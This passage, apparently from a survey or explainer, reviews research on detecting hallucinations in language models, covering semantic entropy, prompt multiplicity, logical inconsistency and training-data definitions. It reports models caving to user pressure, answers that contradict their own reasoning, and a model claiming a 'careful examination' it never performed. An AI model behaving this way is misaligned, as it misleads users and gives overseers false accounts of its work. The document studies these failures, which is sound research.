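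A model can also be wrong to retract an earlier statement openly. *MultiChallenge* (2025), a benchmark of long conversations, includes one in which a model explains how to set up an e-reader and lists registration as the step after connecting to Wi-Fi. Later the user says that the device is connected and that only choosing a book remains, "right?" Most of the leading models tested agreed, contradicting the earlier instructions. A model that apologised for mentioning registration would have satisfied the rule about retractions but still misled the user.

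In *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied how 17 models respond to suggestions in conversations about clinical questions. Models that had first declined to answer switched to correct and incorrect suggestions at nearly the same rate, up to 50%. These switches are not contradictions, because declining to answer makes no medical claim. But they suggest that when a model changes its answer at a user's prompting, the change alone is little evidence that the new answer is better.

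Models can also give up positions that were right. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (2026), researchers argued with models using a planned series of challenges meant to force them into contradictions. In autumn 2025, every model they tested gave way, typically within three to eight turns. Some models released a few months later resisted the social pressure that had worked before and gave way only to arguments about evidence and about the debate itself. Comparing the turns shows that a model changed its position, but a tester needs the facts to know whether it corrected itself or merely gave in.

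### Asking the same question again

Li and colleagues noticed that contradictions tend to occur where a model is less certain. They measured uncertainty by the entropy of the model's next-word probabilities, which is zero when one word has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads over more words. In two Qwen models, average entropy was higher in the contradictory passages than in the stories as a whole, by 12% in one model and 19% in the other.

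A single answer may not reveal the model's uncertainty. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai in three attempts. None of the answers contradicted itself, so the researchers found the conflict only by asking more than once. Because the model samples its output, asking again shows what else it might have written.

Comparing the answers word for word doesn't work well, because "1889" and "The tower was finished in 1889" would count as different. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, dealt with this by comparing meanings. They sampled ten answers to each question and had a second model decide whether each answer implied another and vice versa. If the implication ran both ways, the two answers went into the same group. The entropy of the groups is the semantic entropy:

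semantic entropy = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

Here p(c) is the probability that an answer falls in group c, and the sum runs over all the groups. The full method works out p(c) from the probabilities that the model gave to the sampled answers. A simpler "discrete" version, for models that don't reveal their probabilities, uses the share of answers in each group. Suppose that a user asks ten times when the Eiffel Tower was completed, this time without supplying a note:

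| Ten answers | Groups | Discrete semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 1889 every time, in different words | 1 | 0 |
| 1889 six times, 1887 three times, 1899 once | 3 | 0.90 |
| a different year each time | 10 | 2.30 |
| 1899 every time | 1 | 0 |

The value in the second row is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23. Every answer in the last row is wrong, but that row has the same score as the first.

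Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on 30 combinations of models and question sets. On average, semantic entropy rated a randomly chosen right answer as more reliable than a randomly chosen wrong one 79.0% of the time, compared with 69.1% for entropy over exact wordings. The grouping can go wrong. When a model answered a question about a satellite TV launch with "1998" once and "1 October 1998" twice, the program put the year and the full date in separate groups and reported uncertainty, though the answers agree.

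Checking a paragraph takes extra steps, because two versions of a biography might differ only in that one mentions family and the other mentions work. The researchers therefore split GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and compared several answers to each question.

### What "confabulation" means here

Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to catch confabulations, which they define as claims that are "both wrong and arbitrary", meaning that the answer depends on irrelevant details such as the random numbers used in sampling. When asked for the target of the drug sotorasib, for example, a model sometimes gives the correct answer, KRAS G12C, and sometimes incorrectly gives KRAS G12D. They exclude cases where a model is consistently wrong because of errors in its training data, lies in pursuit of a reward, or fails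 systematically at reasoning. These errors may look the same as confabulations to a user, but Farquhar and colleagues believe they have different causes and need different remedies.

Semantic entropy measures only the "arbitrary" part of this definition. It scores the question rather than each answer, so "G12C" and "G12D" get the same score when both come from the same set of samples. A high score is a reason to distrust whichever answer the user received, but that answer may be right.

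This is still the usual sense of "confabulation" in work on language models. For example, *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* describes confabulated answers as arbitrary or inconsistent across repeated generations.

### Changing the prompt

A tester can also change parts of the prompt that shouldn't affect the answer, instead of repeating the question exactly. Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, did this with 16 open models and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. Depending on the set, they shuffled the answer options, changed the examples that came before the question, or paraphrased the prompt. They found that a model's overall accuracy often barely changed while its answers to individual questions changed a great deal, a pattern they call prompt multiplicity.

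Across 20 orderings of the answer options, Llama 2 13B Chat gave more than one answer to 60.5% of the questions in Med-HALT, a set of medical questions. Its accuracy varied little between orderings, with an average of 34.8% and a standard deviation of 0.42 percentage points. Llama 3 8B Instruct had almost the same accuracy, 34.6%, but its answers changed on only 31.0% of the questions.

A question counts towards those percentages if even one prompt produces a different answer. Ganesh and colleagues sort the questions by a less strict measure, the probability that two randomly chosen prompts lead to the same answer. If 18 of 20 prompts produce one answer and two produce another, this is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, just above their cut-off of 0.8. They label a question above the cut-off "prompt-agnostic factuality" if the usual answer is right and "prompt-agnostic error" if it is wrong. They call everything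 below it randomness, including right answers, because another prompt might have produced a wrong one. On Med-HALT and TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, models typically answered 25–30% of the questions correctly but were consistently right on only 15–20%.

Most errors on TruthfulQA were persistent, while errors on Med-HALT were far more random. Depending on the model, answers changed on 14–23% of the TruthfulQA questions and 31–70% of the Med-HALT questions. Part of this gap may come from how the researchers varied the prompts. For TruthfulQA, they reordered six example questions that precede the real one, but for Med-HALT they reordered the question's own answer options, which seems more likely to change the answer.

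Persistent and random errors also do different kinds of harm. One Med-HALT question concerns a pregnant woman whose doctors are testing her for Lyme disease. Llama 3 8B and its Instruct version made the same mistake on the standard form of the question. When the order of the options changed, Llama 3 8B chose different drugs, which would confuse a doctor but might alert them to a problem. The Instruct version kept choosing tetracycline, which has known risks in pregnancy.

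### Errors that go away when the wording changes

Kim and colleagues took factual questions that Llama 3.1 8B or Gemma 3 12B had answered incorrectly and tested whether the model could ever get them right. They asked again with up to 30 paraphrases, several instructions and five sampling settings, none of which gave the model new information. If at least one attempt produced the right answer, they call the original error a semantic illusion. If every attempt produced a confident wrong answer, they call it a confabulation. They don't count an error as a hallucination if the model never got the answer right but expressed uncertainty at least once.

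The name "semantic illusion" comes from psychology. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two", even though they know the ark was Noah's.

With ten paraphrases, 62% of the errors were semantic illusions, 36% were confabulations and 2% were expressions of uncertainty. The researchers then added an instruction inviting the model to say "I don't know" when uncertain. Semantic illusions changed little, at 64%, but confabulations fell to 4% and expressions of uncertainty rose to 32%. Many of the confabulations were therefore answers to questions on which the model would express doubt if the prompt invited it.

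The distinction does help predict which errors are easy to fix. Seven methods that rely on estimates of uncertainty corrected an average of 29.5% of the semantic illusions they flagged, but only 3.9% of the confabulations. Methods that use outside knowledge corrected about 20% of the confabulations.

It is less clear whether a semantic illusion shows that the model knows the fact. Kim and colleagues take one right answer as a sign that the model can access it, but in the typical semantic illusion, Gemma answered correctly on only 17% of the paraphrases and Llama on 13%. A model that guesses among a few plausible answers will also sometimes be right. The researchers checked that the paraphrases did not hint at the answer, but that doesn't rule out lucky guesses. They note that their count of confabulations is an upper bound, since testing another paraphrase can turn a confabulation into a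 semantic illusion but never the reverse.

Kim and colleagues use "confabulation" in largely the opposite sense to Farquhar and colleagues, even though Yarin Gal is an author of both papers. Kim's team bases its usage on the clinical term, which describes a patient filling a gap in memory with a false story, and argues that an error no rewording can correct suggests such a gap. The table shows how the three teams would label a wrong answer, leaving aside expressions of uncertainty and the exact cut-offs.

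| Answers when someone asks again | Farquhar and colleagues | Ganesh and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| vary, and are sometimes right | confabulation | randomness | semantic illusion |
| vary, but are never right | confabulation | randomness | confabulation |
| are always the same wrong answer | not a confabulation | prompt-agnostic error | confabulation |

DeepSeek's guesses at Kalai's birthday belong in the middle row, unless some rewording of the question gets the model to give the right date. The two senses of "confabulation" agree on that row but disagree on the sotorasib answers in the first row and the stable errors in the last.

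### Why stable falsehoods escape

Llama 3 8B Instruct consistently named Rosa Parks as the first person in the US civil rights movement to refuse to give up her bus seat to a white passenger, but Claudette Colvin had done so nine months earlier. Ganesh and colleagues suspect that the model learned the better-known version from its training data. Repeating the question can't expose the error. If the model gives nearly all the probability to "Rosa Parks", a hundred samples will agree as closely as they would on a true fact.

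The test results fit this explanation. Ganesh and colleagues tested four existing hallucination-detection scores on three question sets. The scores differed significantly between consistent and inconsistent answers in 11 of the 12 tests, but between right and wrong answers in only six. On TruthfulQA, where most errors are persistent, none of the four separated right answers from wrong ones. The researchers conclude that such methods detect consistency and not correctness. That is a little too strong given the six successes, but it describes the TruthfulQA results well.

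Consistency can fall even as answers improve. For example, Llama 3 8B Instruct usually stated that a bar owner named Tarracino retired in 1992. When the researchers added a search tool, some phrasings of the prompt retrieved a document with the correct year, 1989, and the model answered correctly. Other phrasings didn't retrieve it, and the model still answered 1992. The probability that two prompts would produce the same answer fell from 0.82 to 0.45, so a tester who looked only at consistency would have concluded that the search tool made the answers worse.

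Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed (2026), in *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations*, call these stable errors "stubborn hallucinations", as opposed to "transient" ones that vary from sample to sample. Because a stubborn error looks just like knowledge in the output, they search for a difference inside the model. They add a little random noise to the numbers that represent the question and measure how this changes the gradient, the signal that would adjust the model's parameters in training. They hypothesise that a fact learned from many contexts will withstand the noise better than a memorised mistake. They report that the method detects confident errors better than entropy does. However, it needs access to the model's parameters, which users of most commercial models don't have.

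## Checking output against logic

Logic determines which claims follow from others and which cannot be true together. A model's output can violate logic in three ways: a step in its reasoning may not follow from the earlier steps, the final answer may not follow from the steps, or its answers to related questions may be inconsistent. A tester can find the first two errors in a single response but needs at least two responses to find the third.

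### An equation solved wrongly

Huang and colleagues use the term logical inconsistency for a contradiction among a model's reasoning steps, or between the steps and the final answer. They class it as a failure of faithfulness. In their example, a user asks a model to solve 2x + 3 = 11. The model subtracts 3 from both sides to get 2x = 8, announces that it will divide by 2, and gives x = 3. (The survey's main text gives the model's wrong answer as x = 4, which is actually the right one.)

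The answer x = 3 doesn't follow from 2x = 8, but it is also false that 8 divided by 2 is 3. A tester could find the error without reading the steps, because substituting 3 into the left side of the original equation, 2x + 3 = 11, gives 9. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, adopt Huang and colleagues' categories, and their example of logical inconsistency is the answer "50" to "5+5x5". The right answer is 30, but the response contains no steps that 50 could contradict, so the example would illustrate factual error equally well. This overlap is hard to avoid in arithmetic, because a faulty calculation usually produces a false result.

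The categories also overlap in *Detecting LLM Fact-conflicting Hallucinations Enhanced by Temporal-logic-based Reasoning* (2025), which sorted answers that conflicted with facts by what had gone wrong. On average, about half involved a wrong inference and 42% involved wrong knowledge, with an overlap of 7.9% to 21.1%. A scheme that separates "logical" from "factual" errors therefore needs a rule for false claims that come from bad reasoning. One option is a separate category for calculation errors. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a detector, FG-PRM, whose six categories include calculation error and logical inconsistency. The answer x = 3 would presumably be a calculation error.

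### Bad steps and right answers

A step that doesn't follow can still lead to a true conclusion, as with the faulty sum that gave the Eiffel Tower's real age. A tester who looks only at final answers will miss the faulty step.

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) searched for invalid steps in correct answers to problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition. One problem asks for which positive integers n the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive integers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with its thinking mode off, found a solution for n = 1 and tried one set of numbers for n = 2, which failed. It then wrote that "careful examination of the constraints" had ruled out every n from 2 upwards. The answer, n = 1, is correct, but one failed attempt does not show that the equation has no solutions for n ≥ 2.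 In a separate conversation, the same model judged the step invalid.

These shortcuts tended to recur on the same problems. When the researchers generated new answers to problems where a shortcut had already appeared, 65% contained one, compared with a baseline of 18.8%.

A wrong answer can also be consistent with the steps that led to it, if those steps are wrong too. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that had to find the remainder when 1024 is divided by 33. The remainder is 1, since 33 × 31 = 1023, but the model wrote 29. It got three more remainders wrong, used them in later products, and finished with a wrong answer that agreed with its working. Comparing the answer with the steps would not reveal the errors, and correcting only the final number would leave the steps wrong.

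### Answers that abandon the reasoning

Another of Yu and colleagues' examples contains both a bad step and a mismatched answer. The model had to decide which combinations of three clues were enough to identify a number. It correctly showed that clues I and II were enough, and so were I and III. It then wrongly accepted II and III, although they give the same information. Finally, it chose an answer option that conflicted with its correct results.

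Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, measured how often a model's answer departs from its reasoning when a user keeps objecting. They put 700 questions from each of three sets to Qwen3-32B and challenged it eight times on each question without offering new evidence. The challenges included doubt, appeals to experts and suggestions of a wrong answer. A judge model then read only the reasoning and reported which answer the reasoning reached.

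When the model started with the right answer and later gave its first wrong one, its reasoning still reached the right answer in 50.7% and 50.0% of cases on two sets of multiple-choice questions. The figure was 32% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. One question was about where tonsil tissue is commonly found. After the user wrote "Are you sure?", the model's reasoning settled on the correct option, C, but it answered D.

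With Qwen's thinking mode off, the rates on the multiple-choice sets fell to 12.8% and 14.6%, and Li and colleagues conclude that reasoning creates the gap. However, the model also gave way much more often with thinking off, on 30.1% of questions in one set compared with 12.0% with it on. Multiplying the two rates suggests that the mismatch occurred on roughly 6% of that set's questions with thinking on and 4% with it off, a much smaller difference.

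The labels seem fairly reliable. When GPT-4o re-read a sample of the reasoning, it agreed with 86% of the labelled mismatches, disagreed with 1%, and reached no verdict on the rest. But the rates apply to a model under sustained pressure, not in ordinary use. They also exclude the reverse mismatch, where the reasoning reaches a wrong answer and the model gives the right one.

Li and colleagues tried to repair mismatches between the answer and the reasoning by making the answer fit the reasoning, but accuracy fell on both multiple-choice sets. They attribute the drop to the reasoning text, which also contains the user's wrong suggestion when the user pressures the model.

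A tester can't look for mismatches without seeing the reasoning, and some companies show only a summary of it or hide it entirely. Yu and colleagues point out that even the full text may not record how the model computed its answer.

### Answers to related questions

A related question can expose a stable error that repeating the original question would miss. Suppose a model always answers "yes" when asked whether X is larger than Y. If it also answers "yes" when asked whether Y is larger than X, at least one answer is wrong.

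Arcuschin and colleagues tested this with 4,834 pairs of questions about fairly obscure subjects, such as places, people, books and films. One question asks whether Lota, in Chile, has a larger area than Buffalo, New York, and its partner asks whether Buffalo has a larger area than Lota. Answering "No" to both would be consistent if the areas were equal, so the researchers left out pairs with very similar values. They had each model answer every question ten times, reasoning step by step before each answer.

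A pair counted as contradictory if at least 15 of its 20 responses gave the same answer, "yes" or "no". The model also had to lean towards that answer, by at least five percentage points, across all questions of the same kind, such as those about which of two books is shorter. These are the results for every model, all of them now old:

| Model | Contradictory pairs |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
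| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| Qwen 32B | 4.50% |
| Llama 3.1 70B (pretraining only) | 3.25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.17% |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 2.09% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (no thinking) | 1.84% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 1.23% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 0.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.45% |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 0.37% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (up to 64,000 tokens of thinking) | 0.25% |
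| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (up to 1,024 tokens of thinking) | 0.04% |

The test picks out systematic contradictions, so the rates don't show how often a user who asked both questions once would get contradictory answers. A model that guessed at random would contradict itself on half the pairs, but few of those pairs would count because it would rarely give the same answer 15 times out of 20. Declining to answer also improves a model's score. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the smaller thinking budget gave no definite answer at least once on 27.1% of the questions, compared with 6.5% for the larger budget.

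Some of the questions may also be ambiguous. One of the researchers checked a sample and judged about 2% of the pairs unclear, which is higher than the better models' total contradiction rate. To remove one source of ambiguity, the researchers ran a further test that compared latitudes only between places with nearly the same longitude, and vice versa. GPT-4o-mini still contradicted itself on 9.06% of these pairs, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o did not contradict themselves on any.

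Individual responses often look sound. When asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered "no" 198 times out of 200, on the grounds that India is in the northern hemisphere. When asked whether the Salar de Arizaro is south of the Ajay River, it also answered "no" 126 times out of 200. One of those responses gave the reason that "south of" has little meaning for places on different continents.

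More often, models changed the facts, such as a film's release date, from one response to the other. For the typical model, only the facts changed in 52% of the contradictory pairs, and only the argument changed in 18%. When only the facts change, each response may be valid reasoning from its own premises, so a tester who reads the responses separately may find no logical error.

Arcuschin and colleagues call the contradictory pairs "unfaithful", meaning that the stated reasoning does not reflect how the model reached its answer. They suspect that the model leans towards an answer first and then produces reasons for it, but they acknowledge that the wording of a question may instead affect which facts the model recalls. The two answers are incompatible under either explanation.

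### What logic cannot rule out

A set of claims is consistent if they could all be true at once. This is a very weak requirement. A carefully plotted novel meets it, and so does a detailed biography of a person who never existed.

Valid reasoning doesn't guarantee truth either. If the model with the mistaken note about the Eiffel Tower had written "1899, so it was 101 years old in 2000", the arithmetic would have been right but the age wrong. Heyman and Zylberberg (2025), in *Reasoning Large Language Model Errors Arise from Hallucinating Critical Problem Features*, found a similar problem in six reasoning models asked to colour the points of a network so that no two connected points shared a colour. The models often assumed connections that the prompt had not mentioned, and these appeared to explain a significant fraction of every model's wrong answers and the vast majority for some. A check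 of the logic alone will miss an invented connection if the model reasons correctly from it, but comparing the model's premises with the prompt will expose it. Logical checks can detect much more when they start from premises that the tester trusts, which is how van Deemter used logic to compare output with input data.

### Proofs and ordinary prose

Claims in a formal language can be checked exactly. A proof checker is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, so it would reject the step from 2x = 8 to x = 3. Somebody still has to translate the problem into the formal language, and the program can't check whether the translation matches the original question.

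Checking a proof written in prose is much less certain. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) tested AI checkers on 11 valid and 10 invalid proofs. GPT-5.4 and two other baselines accepted invalid proofs and rejected valid ones over pedantic objections. A system with strict rules for examining each step found the flaw in all 10 invalid proofs but accepted only 8 of the 11 valid ones.

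The survey *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) does not equate "logic-based hallucination" with formal error, because reasoning in natural language relies on context and implicit assumptions. This makes the category more realistic but harder to apply. For example, *HalluClear* (2026), a study of agents that operate apps and websites, reserves "logical hallucination" for invalid deductions. In its example, an agent reasons that it must navigate back to reach meeting information, then clicks "Back". The study calls this a breakdown in logic because going back has nothing to do with reaching the information. But the agent may have reasoned validly from a false belief about where the app keeps that information, in which case the error is factual.

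People don't always agree on whether an inference is valid. Two members of Yu and colleagues' laboratory independently labelled 334 reasoning steps. Their agreement on which inferences were invalid was 0.730 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed perfectly on whether the final answer contradicted the steps, but only four of the 48 cases contained such a contradiction.

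### Whether reasoning errors are hallucinations

Researchers disagree about whether any of these errors should count as hallucination. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025) lists logical inconsistency as a separate category of hallucination, alongside factual and faithfulness errors, and applies it even to factually accurate responses. The main reason for counting these errors is that faulty reasoning can mislead a reader in the same way as an invented fact, because both are fluent and look well supported. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* argues that reasoning errors are harder to detect than traditional hallucinations, and potentially more harmful, because they are part of a structured argument.

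By contrast, *Beyond Functional Correctness* (2024), a study of AI-written code, excludes errors of logical reasoning from hallucination. It counts only direct conflicts with the user's request, not those that become apparent only through deduction. This keeps the category narrow, but an error's classification then depends on how hard the error is to find.

Liu and colleagues also want a narrower term, writing that "we do not call every wrong answer a hallucination". They reserve the word for a false picture of the world, not for a poor plan based on a correct one. But their formal definition requires only one false claim, so x = 3 would still count as a hallucination if the reference included the rules of arithmetic. Their distinction works better for an agent that makes a bad chess move than for a model that states a false result.

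A practical argument for keeping reasoning errors separate, even if they count as hallucinations, is that they need different fixes. *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Language Models* attributes factual hallucinations mostly to missing or incorrect knowledge, and logic-based ones mainly to trouble combining information and reasoning through it. Looking up a source can correct a wrong date but won't help a model that divides 8 by 2 and gets 3. Yu and colleagues include reasoning errors in their definition of hallucination but record four kinds separately, because each needs a different fix: unsupported premises, invalid inferences, reuse of earlier errors, and contradictions between the answer and the reasoning steps.

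Separate counts seem most useful, since a single total would be hard to interpret. If every faulty step counts as a hallucination, a model's hallucination rate on a mathematics test is little more than its error rate. If no faulty step counts, the total could miss Claude's claim of a "careful examination" in its response to the Putnam problem. That phrase covers a gap in the proof, but it also describes work that appears nowhere in the response, so it is much closer to an invented citation than to a division error.

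## Checking output against the training data

A model can reason without error and still give a false answer because its training data were wrong or out of date. In HalluLens, Bang and colleagues argue that such an answer is not a hallucination. They define hallucination as output inconsistent with what the model had access to, meaning its training data and the prompt. Factuality is whether the output is correct, which has to be judged against an authority outside the model. They add that this authority can be hard to choose and sometimes controversial, whereas a model's training data and prompt are fixed.

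By this definition, the model with a 2023 cut-off that names Tokyo as the site of the latest Summer Olympics is out of date but not hallucinating. It would be hallucinating if it named Cape Town, which has never held the games. Now suppose the user supplies a document that puts the 2024 games on Mars and asks where the document says they took place. Answering "Paris" would be a hallucination because it contradicts the document, even though Paris is the true location.

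The distinction is useful because the two failures need different remedies. A model can avoid inventing games in Cape Town by abstaining when it lacks the answer. To answer correctly about Paris, it also needs newer information, for example from a search tool.

### New meanings for "extrinsic" and "intrinsic"

For Ji and colleagues, both terms describe how output relates to the source: intrinsic hallucinations contradict it, and extrinsic ones are neither supported nor contradicted by it. Bang and colleagues redefine extrinsic hallucination as output that is inconsistent with the training data and that the prompt neither supports nor refutes. They also widen intrinsic hallucination to cover anything inconsistent with the prompt, including claims that the prompt merely fails to support. (Ziwei Ji is an author of both papers, so this is a deliberate revision.)

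The new categories overlap. The summary in the earlier example adds vaccine trials in China to an article that never mentions them. Ji and colleagues call this addition extrinsic. Under the new definitions, it is intrinsic because the article doesn't support it, and it is also extrinsic if the training data don't support it either.

### Three tests

Bang and colleagues recommend existing tests for intrinsic hallucination but built three new ones for extrinsic hallucination. A program generates new questions for each evaluation, so developers can't accidentally train a model on the test.

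PreciseWikiQA consists of 5,000 short questions, such as who relieved General Douglas MacArthur in April 1951. A language model writes the questions from sections of Wikipedia pages of varying prominence. The test has three measures: the share of questions the tested model declines, the share of its attempted answers that are wrong, and the share of all questions it answers correctly. Bang and colleagues call the first measure the "false refusal rate" because they assume every answer was in the training data.

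LongWiki has 250 questions that need answers of at least a paragraph, such as a request to describe the effects of Cyclone Bejisa on the island of Réunion. A language model splits each answer into claims and checks them against passages from Wikipedia. Precision is the share of claims that the passages support. Since a model could get high precision by writing one safe sentence, the test also measures recall, which compares the number of supported claims with a target of 32.

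NonExistentRefusal uses names of things that don't exist. Some combine parts of real names for animals, plants, bacteria or medicines, as in "Penapis lusitanica". Others are for businesses, events and products that language models made up, such as a Hong Kong bookstore called Storyhouse. The researchers checked the made-up names with a search engine to make sure nothing real had the same name. A model fails if it describes the thing as though it existed.

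These are results for four of the 13 models, all of them now old:

| Model | Short questions declined | Wrong when it answered | Right, out of all short questions | Claims supported in long answers | Invented names accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4% | 45% | 53% | 71% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57% | 27% | 32% | 57% | 7% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 57% | 56% | 19% | 57% | 37% |
| Mistral 7B | 8% | 81% | 17% | 39% | 86% |

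No single number summarises these results. GPT-4o answered more of the short questions correctly than Llama did, but it also gave wrong answers to about 43% of all the questions, compared with 12% for Llama. Llama accepted far fewer invented names, while GPT-4o was more accurate in long answers.

A model can pass the test of invented names without detecting that the names are invented. The Gemma models refused to discuss both real and invented medicines, so those refusals aren't evidence that they can distinguish a fake drug from a real one.

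### Wikipedia as a stand-in

Most companies keep their training data secret, so Bang and colleagues can't search the data of most models they test. They assume that most advanced models learned from Wikipedia and check the answers against it. *Lost in Diffusion*, a 2026 study, reuses the three tests. It uses Gemini 2.5 Flash instead of Llama models to write the questions and judge the answers, but it still checks long answers against Wikipedia.

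Wikipedia is also a common reference for factuality. An answer that contradicts it is usually false, so the hallucination score comes close to a factuality score. Bang and colleagues' results support this, since PreciseWikiQA ranked models much as the factuality test SimpleQA does. About 80% of SimpleQA's questions come from Wikipedia, and the researchers suggest that it could approximately measure extrinsic hallucination if testers looked at the share of attempted answers that are wrong. If the same questions can test both factuality and hallucination, the two ideas are much closer in practice than in theory.

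Using Wikipedia as a stand-in for the training data can also give the wrong result by Bang and colleagues' definition. Suppose a model learned a false date from a local history website, and Wikipedia has the right one. The false date agrees with part of the training data, so it isn't a hallucination, but PreciseWikiQA would count it as one. Similarly, true claims that a model learned from a newspaper lower its precision on LongWiki if the Wikipedia passages don't mention them. A web search would confirm many of these claims, but Bang and colleagues left it out because it would add facts from after the training cut-off.

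### Support from any part of the data

Even with complete access to the training data, a tester would need a rule for handling contradictions in it. Bang and colleagues do not count a claim as a hallucination if any part of the training data supports it. They apply the same rule to controversial statements.

This check is very lenient for a model trained on much of the web. Data collected up to September 2023 would include pages from 2018 that call the Rio games of 2016 the latest Summer Olympics. A model that answered "Rio" would therefore pass, even though the data would also include pages about the later Tokyo games. "London" would pass too, because of pages from 2014.

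*Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (2025), an article from the Allen Institute for AI, describes how a team led by Jeffrey Cheng and Marc Marone measured how well a model predicted versions of the same documents from different dates. In many cases, the model's knowledge of a subject stopped well before its official cut-off. One reason is that a recent copy of the web still contains many outdated pages. Another is that when developers remove near-duplicate texts, they may keep the older version.

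*Open Problems and a Hypothetical Path Forward in LLM Knowledge Paradigms*, a 2025 paper on how models store knowledge, gives another example, in which data from 2020 name Boris Johnson as the UK's prime minister and data from 2022 name Rishi Sunak. Pretraining makes a model more likely to produce both statements, typically regardless of their dates or sources. If the data include both, some documents support each answer and others contradict it, so checking against the data can't distinguish between them.

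A stricter rule could favour the claim that appears most often, but common mistakes would then outweigh rare corrections. It could favour the newest documents, but those aren't always right. Or it could favour the most reliable documents, but the tester would then need to decide which sources to trust, and the definition was supposed to make that kind of outside authority unnecessary.

### Imitative falsehoods

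The lenient rule also lets popular myths through. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) calls these errors imitative falsehoods, meaning false answers that are likely given the text a model learned from. One example is GPT-3's answer that coughing can help stop a heart attack. The paper contrasts such errors with GPT-3's answer of 14812 to 1241 × 123, where the correct answer is 152643. GPT-3 got the multiplication wrong because it hadn't learned the pattern well enough, whereas training on human text rewards a model for repeating a common myth.

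Lin and colleagues wrote 817 questions that some people would answer falsely, on subjects including health, law and conspiracy theories. They tried many of the questions on GPT-3 and removed those it consistently got right. The best model they tested, a version of GPT-3, gave truthful answers to 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. An answer such as "No comment" counted as truthful, and only 21% of the model's answers were both truthful and informative.

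Larger models generally did worse. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model answered that you can't see anything in it, while the largest answered that you get seven years of bad luck. One would expect this if larger models are better at learning what people write, including their superstitions.

Another possible explanation is that the wording of the questions confused larger models. Lin and colleagues tested this by changing one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, and the larger models then did better than the smaller ones. Paraphrasing the original questions made little difference to the scores. These results support imitation as the explanation, but the researchers didn't trace individual answers to documents, and they acknowledge that some other weakness related to the questions' meaning could be responsible.

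Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, studied the same problem in a setting where the training data were fully known. Small models learned from mathematics problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one. Krestnikov measured how much probability a model gave the correct solution, as a share of the total for that solution and every incorrect one that the program generating the errors could have produced:

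share = P(correct) ÷ [P(correct) + sum of P(incorrect)]

A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its data would score 50%. The largest model in the main experiment, with 86 million parameters, scored 59.0% when the errors were random. When all the errors on a type of problem followed the same false rule, that model scored 48.8%, and the smaller models did no better. Training therefore gave some protection against random errors but none against consistent ones, except for one false rule in a separate experiment, where the score was 55.6%. The models are tiny by current standards, but many myths resemble the consistent rule because the people who repeat them all give the same wrong answer.

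Bang and colleagues exclude TruthfulQA from their hallucination tests because models' errors on it often come from falsehoods in the training data, and because the right answers to many of its questions change with time. They also think it has become a poor test of factuality, since many models have probably trained on the questions and some of the official answers are doubtful. For example, when asked what "WIKI" stands for, Llama 3.1 models explained that "wiki" comes from the Hawaiian "wikiwiki". This counted as wrong because the official answer is that it doesn't stand for anything.

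Developers benefit from knowing that a myth came from the training data, because teaching a model to abstain when it is uncertain may not help if the model is confident in the myth. The source doesn't change the danger to a user with chest pain who is told to cough.

### Whether the right or the wrong fact was in the data

HALoGEN keeps such errors within the definition of hallucination and uses the training data to explain them. Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025), in *HALoGEN*, count a claim as a hallucination if it conflicts with established knowledge or with supplied text. They then sort hallucinations into three types:

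- **Type A:** the correct fact was in the training data, but the model still got it wrong.
- **Type B:** an incorrect fact was in the training data, or the model took a fact out of context.
- **Type C:** neither the correct nor the incorrect fact was in the training data.

An error can be both Type A and Type B. For example, training data might include news reports that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii and claims on conspiracy websites that he was born in Kenya. Liu and colleagues point out that this scheme still needs an outside standard of truth to find hallucinations in the first place. Bang and colleagues would not count "Kenya" as a hallucination, because some of the data supports it.

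The benchmark has 10,923 prompts for nine tasks, including writing code, finding scientific references and summarising articles. Programs split the output into small units and check each against a suitable reference. For code, the unit is the name of a package (a bundle of ready-made code), and the reference is the official index of Python packages. The researchers tested 14 models, all now old. On tasks where a model should answer, GPT-4's share of hallucinated units ranged from 3% for summaries to 86% for a set of yes-or-no questions requiring justifications.

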